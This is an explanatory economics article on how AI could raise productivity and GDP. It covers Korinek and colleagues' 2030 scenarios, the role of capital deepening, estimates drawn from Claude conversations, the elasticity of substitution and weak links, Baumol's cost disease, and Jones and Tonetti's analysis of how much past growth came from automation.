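The figures for 2026 are based on measurements. The 14 percent is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Use that only assists a worker counts half. The share averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. Because Claude is one of several AI assistants, these figures are a rough guide to AI use in general.

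To estimate diffusion, Korinek and colleagues start from a US Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. These were mostly larger firms and accounted for 32 percent of employment. But a firm that uses AI typically uses it for only a few tasks and only some of the time, so they set diffusion at 10 percent. Their estimates of the savings come from field trials and from firms at the forefront of AI use.

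All the values for 2030 are assumptions. The range for affected tasks is based on published ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The range for diffusion is below the recent pace at which people have adopted language models, because businesses have historically been much slower to adopt new technology.

Diffusion matters as much as ability here, because the two are multiplied and doubling either one doubles the gain. Anton Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI which "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. He expects the next year or two to show how fast abilities, adoption and savings are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

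The older estimates resemble the scenarios in the share of the economy's tasks for which businesses use AI. Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives 4.6 percent after ten years, close to the 4 percent in the modest scenario. Multiplying Aghion and Bunel's gives 30 percent, as in the extreme scenario, but the extreme scenario reaches that share by 2030 and saves much more on each task.

By Korinek and colleagues' cautious measure, AI use had already reached 1.4 percent in mid-2026, nearly a third of what Acemoglu expected after a decade. The definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, but Acemoglu's figure now looks low as a forecast of how widely people will use AI. It may still be about right as a forecast of how much they will save.

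MIT Stone Center converts the scenarios' TFP gains into average rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year from 2024 to 2030. Much of the gain comes late in the period, which the averages don't show. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the last twelve months, compared with 1 percent a year without AI.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In the three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. Each of these gains is more than twice the TFP gain in the same scenario, and capital deepening accounts for most of the difference between the two.

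Suppose a business pays people $100 a year to review contracts, and AI then does the work for $64. This 36 percent saving is the average in the substantial scenario. The $64 pays for capital such as chips and data centres. In the model, renting capital costs 11.5 percent of its value per year, so $64 a year rents about $557 of capital, which somebody has to build. The people who reviewed the contracts can now produce something else.

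Output would rise even if AI saved the business nothing. Machines would review the contracts at the old cost, and the people who used to review them would add to output elsewhere. Total factor productivity (TFP) would stay the same, because the extra output would come from using more capital.

In the substantial scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 13.8 percent larger than without AI. Capital receives an average of about 42 percent of income over the period, so the extra capital raises output by about 5.6 percent. Higher total factor productivity adds 3.1 percent, and higher unemployment subtracts about 0.5 percent. Compounded, these effects raise output by 8.3 percent.

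Someone must save or borrow to pay for the extra capital, and capital loses 5 percent of its value each year in the model. A rise in GDP that comes from capital deepening therefore overstates how much more people can consume.

#### The output equation

Korinek and colleagues give an approximate equation for the gain in output per worker:

Δ ln(Y/L) ≈ m·d·a + (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d − (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a − σ·(s_K/s_L)·Δ ln r

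The left side is the log difference in output per worker between an economy with AI and the same economy without it. The new symbols are ψ, the fraction of its work that AI does without a person; ρ, the number of new tasks for people per automated task; σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks; s_K and s_L, capital's and labour's shares of income (0.4 and 0.6); and r, the rental price of capital. The substantial scenario has ψ = 0.75, ρ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

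The savings on tasks, m·d·a, are 0.12 × 0.45, or 5.4 percent. This equals the TFP gain of 3.2 percent divided by the labour share. It is larger than the TFP gain because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital, even if AI automates nothing.

The next term, (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d, is the share of work that moves from people to machines. AI does 12 percent of the work and three-quarters of that without a person, which moves 9 percent of the work to capital. One new task for people appears for every four that AI automates, so the net shift is 6.75 percent. This term doesn't depend on how much a business saves by automating a task, because the whole task now needs capital even if the saving is small.

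The equation then subtracts (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a, which comes to 2 percent, because cheaper tasks take up less of total spending. With σ at 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the cost of a task leads people to buy only about 5 percent more of it. They therefore spend less on it, and the task requires less capital than it would have at the old price.

The last term accounts for scarcer capital. Businesses competing for chips and data centres push up the rental price of capital by 4.6 percent, so they use less of it than they would have at the old price. This takes off another 1.5 percent.

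| Contribution to output per worker (log points × 100) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on tasks | 1.2 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| Work that moves to capital | 1.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| Lower spending on cheaper tasks | −0.3 | −2.0 | −10.8 |
| Dearer capital | −0.3 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Sum (with rounding) | 1.6 | 8.6 | 34.6 |
| The sum as a percentage gain | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
| GDP gain in the full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

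The approximation works well for the modest scenario and badly for the extreme one, where the changes are large. It also leaves out unemployment. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher than without AI and cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower. If cognitive wages fell fast enough to keep almost everyone in work, GDP would be 36.6 percent higher and cognitive wages 42.2 percent lower.

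Whether AI automates or augments makes no difference to TFP, but it greatly affects GDP. If AI in the substantial scenario only helped people and never replaced them, the same savings would raise output by about 5 percent instead of 9 percent, according to the equation.

#### How readily the economy can add capital

The amount of capital that automation attracts depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and rerun the scenarios with other values.

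| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, this number can double the gain in GDP. It also determines whether the average worker gains or loses. If capital is plentiful, its price barely rises and most of the benefit goes to wages. If it is scarce, its owners collect the benefit, and wages can end up lower than without AI.

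Nobody has measured the right value for AI. The economists used 3, half of an earlier estimate of how much wealth households would accumulate over decades. Five years of saving at historical rates would produce a lower value. The economists justify the higher one by arguing that the capital is mainly computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build.

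That argument is stronger for the United States than for the world, because American companies can raise money abroad. The world as a whole has no outside source of money, so a data centre in Texas may mean less investment somewhere else. The lower rows of the table are therefore harder to justify for gross world product, and the gain from capital deepening is likely to be smaller than in the American scenarios.

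### What the scenarios leave out

Several omissions make the estimates too low. The model leaves out improvements in robots, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out improvements in tasks that machines already did before 2024, such as welding car bodies.

The estimates are also too high because the model includes unemployment but not the fall in demand it causes. People who lose their jobs spend less, and businesses that sell less lay off more people, which can deepen a slump. The model also leaves out financial crises, political reactions and catastrophes, any of which could reduce output sharply. The effect would probably be greatest in the extreme scenario, which has the most unemployment.

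Some benefits of AI wouldn't appear in GDP under any model. When people use AI to plan their own meals or sort out their own paperwork, they save time, but nobody sells anything.

How the model treats research matters most for growth after 2030. The model lets AI speed up the discovery of new ideas, but the effect is tiny. By 2030, the stock of ideas is 0.07 percent larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent larger in the substantial one and 0.61 percent larger in the extreme one.

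The numbers are small because of how the model represents research. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so its budget grows only as fast as the economy does. In the extreme scenario, this makes the budget about a third larger in 2030. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and most of that gain would take decades.

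Korinek and colleagues call the result "likely a lower bound". In their model, research makes people more productive at everything they do but doesn't automate any more tasks, so better AI never leads to still better AI. Any such gain has to be included in the assumed savings on tasks. The small effect therefore comes mostly from these assumptions and the short period, and is weak evidence about how much AI could contribute to research.

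### An estimate from conversations with Claude

All the calculations so far take the saving on each task from a few experiments. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) instead sampled 100,000 real conversations with Claude. They had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI, and how long the person had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost about $55 in labour without AI, and using Claude saved about 80 percent of the time. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

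Tamkin and McCrory then applied Hulten's theorem. Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among tasks. They weighted each task by its share of that time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and counted a saving of zero for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They assumed that AI models stay as they were in 2025 and that everyone in the country uses them for all the observed tasks within ten years.

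The result is an extra 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity, or about 1.1 percent a year in TFP. That would double recent productivity growth and is well above Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Software developers contribute 19 percent of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute very little.

The estimate is high because the time saved on each task is large. An 80 percent cut in time is a log saving of 1.6, compared with about 0.24 for Acemoglu's 27 percent productivity gain. Dividing the ten-year gain of roughly 18 percent by 1.6 implies that the affected tasks account for only about 11 percent of US wages, close to the 12 percent of work in the substantial scenario. If the log saving were 0.35, as that scenario assumes for 2026, labour productivity would rise by only about 0.4 percent a year.

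Claude's time estimates are informative but rough. Tamkin and McCrory checked them against 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result given that Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

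A more serious problem is that the conversations leave out the time people spend afterwards checking and correcting what Claude wrote. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Controlled experiments have usually found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some in which AI made people slower. Korinek and colleagues, one of whom is McCrory, use only about a quarter of the log saving from the conversations.

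Tamkin and McCrory also counted every task as a success. Anthropic (2026) published data on how often Claude completes the tasks people give it. Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours, when businesses' own software sent the requests. In chats, where people can correct mistakes as they go, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Allowing for failures lowers Tamkin and McCrory's estimate from 1.8 percent a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and it falls further if tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest.

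Both the original estimate and the correction describe AI as it was around the end of 2025. Leading models can now complete software tasks several times longer than they could then, so the failure rates are probably out of date. But people still have to spend time checking the work of better models, and universal adoption within ten years is still an assumption.

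## Why can unlimited speed at some tasks raise total output only a little?

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings. To estimate how total output changes when AI does a task instantly and almost for free, economists also need to know how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

In the business that needed an hour of task A and an hour of task B for each product, extra A couldn't replace missing B at all. Most production is more flexible. A restaurant that is short of waiters can have its customers order at the counter, but no number of waiters will make up for a missing cook. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. When task A becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to task B, businesses raise the ratio of A to B they use by about σ percent.

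### What σ means for output

Economists often combine tasks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that σ stays the same however much of each task people do. For two tasks, with p standing for (1 − σ)/σ, the function is

Y⁻ᵖ = a × A⁻ᵖ + b × B⁻ᵖ

Y is output, A and B are the amounts of the two tasks, and a and b are weights for how important each task is. If σ is 0.5, p is 1 and the function becomes 1/Y = a/A + b/B.

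Suppose both weights are one half and a business starts with one unit of each task, so its output is 1. AI then raises A to ten units while B stays the same. 1/Y is now 0.05 + 0.5, so output is 1.82. With 1,000 units of A, output is just under 2. It can never exceed 2, because extra A can only shrink the first term toward zero.

| σ | Output with 10 units of A | Output with 1,000 units of A | Output with unlimited A | A's share of spending at 10 units (50% at the start) |
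|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited | 76% |

When σ is below 1, people spend less on a task as it gets cheaper, because they don't want enough extra of it to offset the lower price. For example, mechanisation has shrunk farming to 1 to 2 percent of US output, according to Epoch AI.

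When σ is exactly 1, the share of spending doesn't change when the price changes. A family that always spends a tenth of its income on clothes will buy twice as many if the price halves. Barnett's model of wages, with its fixed exponents for labour, capital and land, also has σ equal to 1.

When σ is above 1, cheaper production attracts so much extra demand that the share rises. Epoch AI's example is British textiles during the Industrial Revolution, when powered looms and spinning machines made cloth far cheaper and the industry grew into a key part of the economy.

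The table's unlimited entries are a good reason to doubt that σ can be 1 or more for the whole economy under extreme changes. If it were, unlimited software alone would make output infinite, even if nobody built another house.

### Weak links

One essential task can limit everything else. A well-known illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between parts of the rocket boosters, brittle enough to leak. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993, as the blog Conversable Economist (2026) recounts. Economists now call a task that limits total output in this way a weak link.

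Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer from the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix (a standard step in statistics) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

#### The formula for unlimited automation

Jones and Tonetti use the CES function to calculate how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. In a competitive market, each term on the right-hand side of the function makes up the same fraction of the total as that task's share of costs. Call the cost share of the automated tasks s. The derivation then takes three steps:

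1. Before automation, the automated tasks contribute a fraction s of the total, and all other tasks contribute 1 − s.
2. As the amount of automated work grows without limit, its term falls to zero (provided that σ is below 1). Only the fraction 1 − s remains, so the new Y⁻ᵖ equals (1 − s) times the old one.
3. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9 percent.

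Jones and Tonetti then consider a much larger group of tasks. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work that AI could one day do entirely. With s at one third and σ at 0.3, output rises to 1.5^0.43 times its old level. They round this to 1.18, although it is closer to 1.19.

| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
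|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The 19 percent figure also appears in accounts of Jones's essay, but for a different case. Conversable Economist reports it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, which fits the formula if σ is 0.2.

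Most of these gains come long before AI's speed becomes unlimited. With σ at 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by 14 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by 18.9 percent, and an unlimited increase would add only about 0.1 percentage points more.

A 19 percent gain is small only in comparison with an infinite speedup. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, far more than Acemoglu's estimate and more than twice Aghion and Bunel's.

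### What changes when workers and capital can move

The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed. That is reasonable for the first months after a sudden change, but it means that people whose work AI has taken over produce nothing and nobody builds more machines or workplaces for everyone else. The same equation can also show what happens when the displaced people work on other tasks and people build more machines and workplaces.

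Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of income, and that σ is 0.3, so p is 7/3. At the start the economy has one unit of each, and output is 1. AI then becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work.

If no workers switch tasks, the cognitive term falls to zero and the other two terms stay at one third each. Y⁻ᵖ is then 2/3, so output is 1.19 times its original level, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

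**The freed workers move to other work.** If they are as productive there as the people already doing it, the amount of other labour doubles. Its term falls from 0.333 to 0.066 because this labour is now less scarce. Y⁻ᵖ is then 0.066 + 0.333 = 0.399, so output is 1.48.

**Capital grows too.** After the workers move, capital is the scarce input. Its rental price rises to 3.7 times the old level, which gives investors a strong reason to add more. If they add capital until it has grown in the same proportion as output, then Y⁻ᵖ = 0.066 + 0.333 × Y⁻ᵖ, so Y⁻ᵖ is 0.099 and output is 2.69.

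The same advance in AI therefore raises output by 19, 48 or 169 percent, depending on what people do with their time and savings. The gain is also large if only half of the freed workers find other work.

| Freed workers who move to other work | Output, capital fixed | Output, capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Half | 1.39 | 2.02 |
| All | 1.48 | 2.69 |

Moving workers and adding capital raise output much more together than separately. Twice as many nurses and electricians can't produce twice as much with the same number of beds and vans.

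If everyone moves to the other occupations before the capital stock has grown, wages there fall by 63 percent because so many people share the same equipment. Once capital catches up, wages rise to 2.7 times their original level.

All three results depend on σ. They are 1.11, 1.30 and 2.38 if σ is 0.2, and 1.5, 2 and 4 if σ is 0.5. Output in the last case at least doubles however low σ is, because the economy has twice as much of the labour it was short of and can build capital to match.

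The 2.7-fold gain would take a long time to reach because it requires so much extra capital. Jones and Tonetti put the US capital stock at about 2.5 times yearly output, so the extra capital would be worth more than four years of current output. Spread over 30 years, the gain would add about 3.4 percentage points a year to growth. The example also assumes that office workers lose nothing by changing occupation, which is far more optimistic than the evidence on displaced workers supports.

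### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also affect growth over time. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of an economy's spending, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Hospitals and schools have to match those wages to keep their staff, even if a nurse or teacher gets no more done in an hour than before. The price of care and teaching therefore rises relative to that of manufactured goods. If σ is below 1, people don't cut back enough to offset the higher price, so these services absorb a growing share of income.

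Overall productivity growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in one half of the economy and not at all in the other, with σ at 0.5 and workers free to move between them. Overall growth starts at 5 percent a year. After 20 years, the fast half receives only 28 percent of spending, and overall growth has slowed to 2.8 percent. After 50 years, its share is 8 percent and overall growth is below 1 percent, although productivity in the fast half is still growing by 10 percent a year. Output per worker has by then more than tripled, but it can never exceed four times its starting level.

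In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this to AI, which they treat as the latest form of automation, a process more than 200 years old. In Baumol's view, essential work that is hard to improve limits growth, so being very good at everything else doesn't remove the limit. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people must always do 5 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

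The cost disease benefits the people who do the scarce work. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. He expects the opposite for drivers for apps such as Uber, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

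An economy can escape the cost disease if machines keep taking over the slow tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data that can train AI to do that task. In this model, a low σ makes full automation more likely. The economy can't concentrate on the tasks AI already does well because it also needs all the others, so people keep doing those and produce the data that trains AI to do them.

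The escape is slow, though. If the capital stock doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people do shrinks roughly as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decline. If it shrank in inverse proportion to the number of years, for example, it would be 10 percent after 10 years, 5 percent after 20, and 1 percent after 100. People keep doing the remaining tasks because they cost less than the machines that could replace them.

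### How strong is the evidence that σ is low?

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 mainly because of research on a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined many earlier estimates and arrived at an average of 0.3. Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7.

These estimates should be higher than σ. When wages rise, a business can use more of the output of its existing machines in place of labour, and it can also buy machines for tasks that people used to do. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, but σ reflects only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

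These upper limits still allow large increases in output. At σ = 0.7, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by 2.6 even if no workers moved to other tasks, compared with 1.19 at σ = 0.3. The argument also relies on a model in which the same σ applies to every pair of tasks, and none of the cited studies measures how well one task replaces another.

#### What computers earn

Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown as computers spread into almost every business and computing became vastly cheaper.

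Spending on computing is also small. AI Frontiers reports that business investment in computers and software is at most around 4 percent of GDP, and that households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computing.

The fall in computing's share of income is good evidence of an elasticity below 1, but not of one as low as 0.3. If the elasticity were 0.3 and computers did only the tasks they did in 2000, every tenfold fall in the price of computing would have cut its share by about four-fifths. The share has fallen by only 30 percent since 2000. If computing became 100 times cheaper over that time, an elasticity of 0.92 would explain the fall.

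Both numbers can be right. If the set of tasks is fixed, cheaper computing may quickly run out of uses, as σ = 0.3 implies. But businesses kept giving computers new tasks, which kept up spending on them. How much AI raises output may likewise depend more on how many other tasks it can take over than on how well it does today's tasks.

The income figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published them in 2024, before most of the recent spending on AI data centres. A lasting rise in computers' share of income would be evidence against a low σ, at least for computing.

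#### An estimate from the pandemic

Barnett argues for a much higher σ in Epoch AI's analysis of what would happen if AI did all work that people can do from home. He used a language model, which classified 34 percent of the tasks in US occupations as remote. He then tried values from 0.5 to 10 for σ between remote and in-person work, and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to in-person tasks. With 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work, US GDP would roughly double at σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at σ = 10.

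Barnett thinks the higher value is more likely, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, but output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people leaving work altogether. He fitted a CES function to the data and got a σ of 12.9, but he tells readers not to take that number literally.

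The pandemic is weak evidence about σ. An accountant working from home still does accounting, so the shift to remote work changed where people did their tasks much more than which tasks the economy used. The jobs that moved were also the easiest to move, and government payments supported spending during the shift. Barnett acknowledges another explanation, that much more than a third of work can be done remotely. He replies that AI would then have a large effect anyway, because it could take over more of the economy.

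He also draws on studies of how easily employers substitute between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates from such studies found that most lie between 1 and 3, and that the true value may be near 4 because studies with low estimates are more likely to be published. But graduates and non-graduates often compete for the same jobs, whereas tax advice cannot replace roof repair, however much of it there is. Even if σ is high for small changes, it may not stay high when remote work grows a thousandfold.

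His low estimate deserves more attention than he gives it. He takes 0.5 from studies of food, which people can hardly replace with other goods, and calls it a pessimistic lower bound, but the studies of capital and labour suggest that 0.5 is a middling value. A doubling of GDP is a very large gain, and about half of it comes from the displaced workers. If none of them moved to other work, output would rise by 52 percent instead of about 90.

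### Can people get around the weak links?

Over longer periods, people can change how they produce things and what they buy, and both changes make substitution easier than it looks at first.

Jones and Tonetti describe tilling the soil as a task that farmers have always had to do, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They count each method as a new procedure for the same task. In their model, a better procedure makes labour or capital more productive but leaves σ unchanged, so inventions can improve a weak link without making it less essential. In practice, some inventions remove the task altogether. A house built from factory-made wall panels needs less bricklaying, even if bricklayers themselves improve slowly.

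Consumers can also switch to cheaper substitutes. If private lessons from human teachers stay expensive while AI tutoring becomes nearly free, some families will choose AI tutoring. Spending on services has grown for a long time, which suggests that such switching has usually been too weak to offset the cost disease, but AI can imitate personal services that earlier machines couldn't.

Redesigning production takes time. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David on electric power in factories. Owners had to rebuild their plants around the electric motor to get the full benefit, and the transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. A σ of 0.3 may therefore be about right for the first decade with a new technology but too low for the fourth.

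The elasticity may also vary between businesses. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) use costs to derive how easily AI replaces labour, rather than assuming it. Training or adapting a model for a task is a fixed cost, so AI has the advantage mainly where a business does the task often enough to spread that cost. On this view, market size helps determine how easily AI can take over a task, and a single σ for the economy is at best an average.

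#### Aiming AI at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model would have looked familiar to an economist ten years ago and leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks. Coey expects companies to direct their research at the bottlenecks instead, because that is most profitable.

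The equation supports him. In the example with three equal shares, if AI is infinitely good at cognitive work and nobody moves to other work, output rises by 19 percent. If new tools also make the other workers 20 percent more productive, it rises by 29 percent. A modest improvement in the scarce tasks raises output far more than any further improvement in the abundant ones. But incentives don't guarantee success. Hospitals have had good reason to save nurses' time for decades and have not always succeeded.

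Coey also points out that the model treats people and machines as alternatives within each task. But many people work with AI on the same task, and if better machines make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, growth should be faster than the model predicts. This seems right for fault-finding, where an electrician can ask an AI model for help, but it matters less for pulling cable through a wall.

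Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers, which companies could expand by investing in AI. But a machine that does a task by itself already counts as capital in Jones and Tonetti's model, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the bottleneck tasks or if they multiplied faster than other capital. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

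#### When machines take over the scarce tasks

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but disputes how long people will remain the bottleneck. It argues that σ stops mattering once machines do the essential tasks, because capital can then expand all of them together. It puts more weight on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic growth. The blogger also expects robots to reach human level at general work around the end of the decade, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones about growth to this forecast.

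The blog's logic is sound, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth can accelerate sharply once the last weak links disappear. The blog's date is much harder to defend. It relies largely on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software work, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical tasks. The blog says that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training, but they also have to be built and paid for in very large numbers. Its objection to Jones and Tonetti's data is stronger, because the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

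Even then, Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to remain, such as the energy supply. In the CES function, energy and land work like any other scarce input. If 5 percent of all spending went to inputs that machines couldn't expand, unlimited amounts of everything else would multiply output by 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and by 20 at σ = 0.5.

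## How much of past growth came from automation?

Machines were taking over tasks long before AI, so the past gives some idea of how much automation adds to output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity (TFP) through 2023. But Jones and Tonetti got their history of which tasks machines took over from ChatGPT, and fairly small errors in that history would change their estimate a lot.

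### The data

Jones and Tonetti take their data on output, labour, capital and incomes from official US statistics on private business, farming and four industries. These statistics show how fast productivity grew, but not which tasks machines took over. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature for this information, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

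For each sector, ChatGPT listed at least a hundred tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how much of each task machines did. On average, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, an annual decline of about 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti call the automation rate.

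They also assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, since work that takes people many hours is often the easiest to mechanise.

### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

Suppose a clerk does a set of calculations for $20. A machine could do them for $30, and its cost falls by 5 percent a year. After eight years the machine also costs about $20, so a business that switches then saves nothing, and its productivity doesn't change. The whole gain comes after the switch, as the machine's cost keeps falling. Ten years later it does the work for $12, while a clerk would still charge $20.

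Jones and Tonetti prove that if costs change smoothly, the switch from workers to machines adds nothing to a whole economy's growth, because businesses switch exactly when the two costs are equal. Automation has contributed most of past growth if the term also includes the machines' later improvement. They compare this to asking how much of US growth came from new companies. Apple and Google, for example, added very little in their first year but a great deal since.

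The equation they use to divide up past growth is

TFP growth = b + s × g

Here g is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people improve at theirs, s is capital's share of income, and b is growth from people getting better at tasks plus all other sources. To find b, Jones and Tonetti start with the 2.3 percent annual growth in output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. Automation adds to this growth because it lets the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, which leaves b at −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and s was 35 percent, so g must be about 3.6 points.

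A value of b near zero means that people have barely improved at their tasks since 1950, unless something else lowered productivity. This is less surprising given that the official figures already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only a little better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

The assumption that costs change smoothly doesn't always hold for AI. In a survey of research on automation, Restrepo describes lower costs as a direct effect of replacing labour with capital, and this happens when a new machine is already much cheaper than the worker. A new language model may take minutes to do a task that its predecessor couldn't do at all and that a professional would charge $50 for. A business that adopts the model saves money on the first day, so the early gains from AI could come faster than those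 from earlier machines did.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines kept improving at the same pace after 1950, but only at the tasks they already did. Because every task is essential, businesses would have spent less and less of their income on the tasks getting cheaper. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, and rapid improvement in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. TFP would have grown at least 1.0 percentage point a year more slowly, rising only about 12 percent from its 1950 level instead of reaching about 2.4 times that level.

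| Sector | TFP growth a year | Machines' lead over people (g) | g if the automation rate is halved | Growth lost, σ = 0.1 | Growth lost, σ = 0.3 | Growth lost, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 0.1 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 1.4 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
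| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | −1.0 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

The values of g (in percentage points a year) and the shares of growth lost are all minimums. With σ at 0.3, machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people in every sector. The loss is smaller in the four industries partly because automation there does not stop until 1987, so the effect has less time to build up.

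The 87 percent describes where growth came from. It is a poor estimate of how much growth a ban on new automation would have prevented, because engineers who couldn't apply machines to new tasks would have worked on something else, perhaps tools that make people better at their work.

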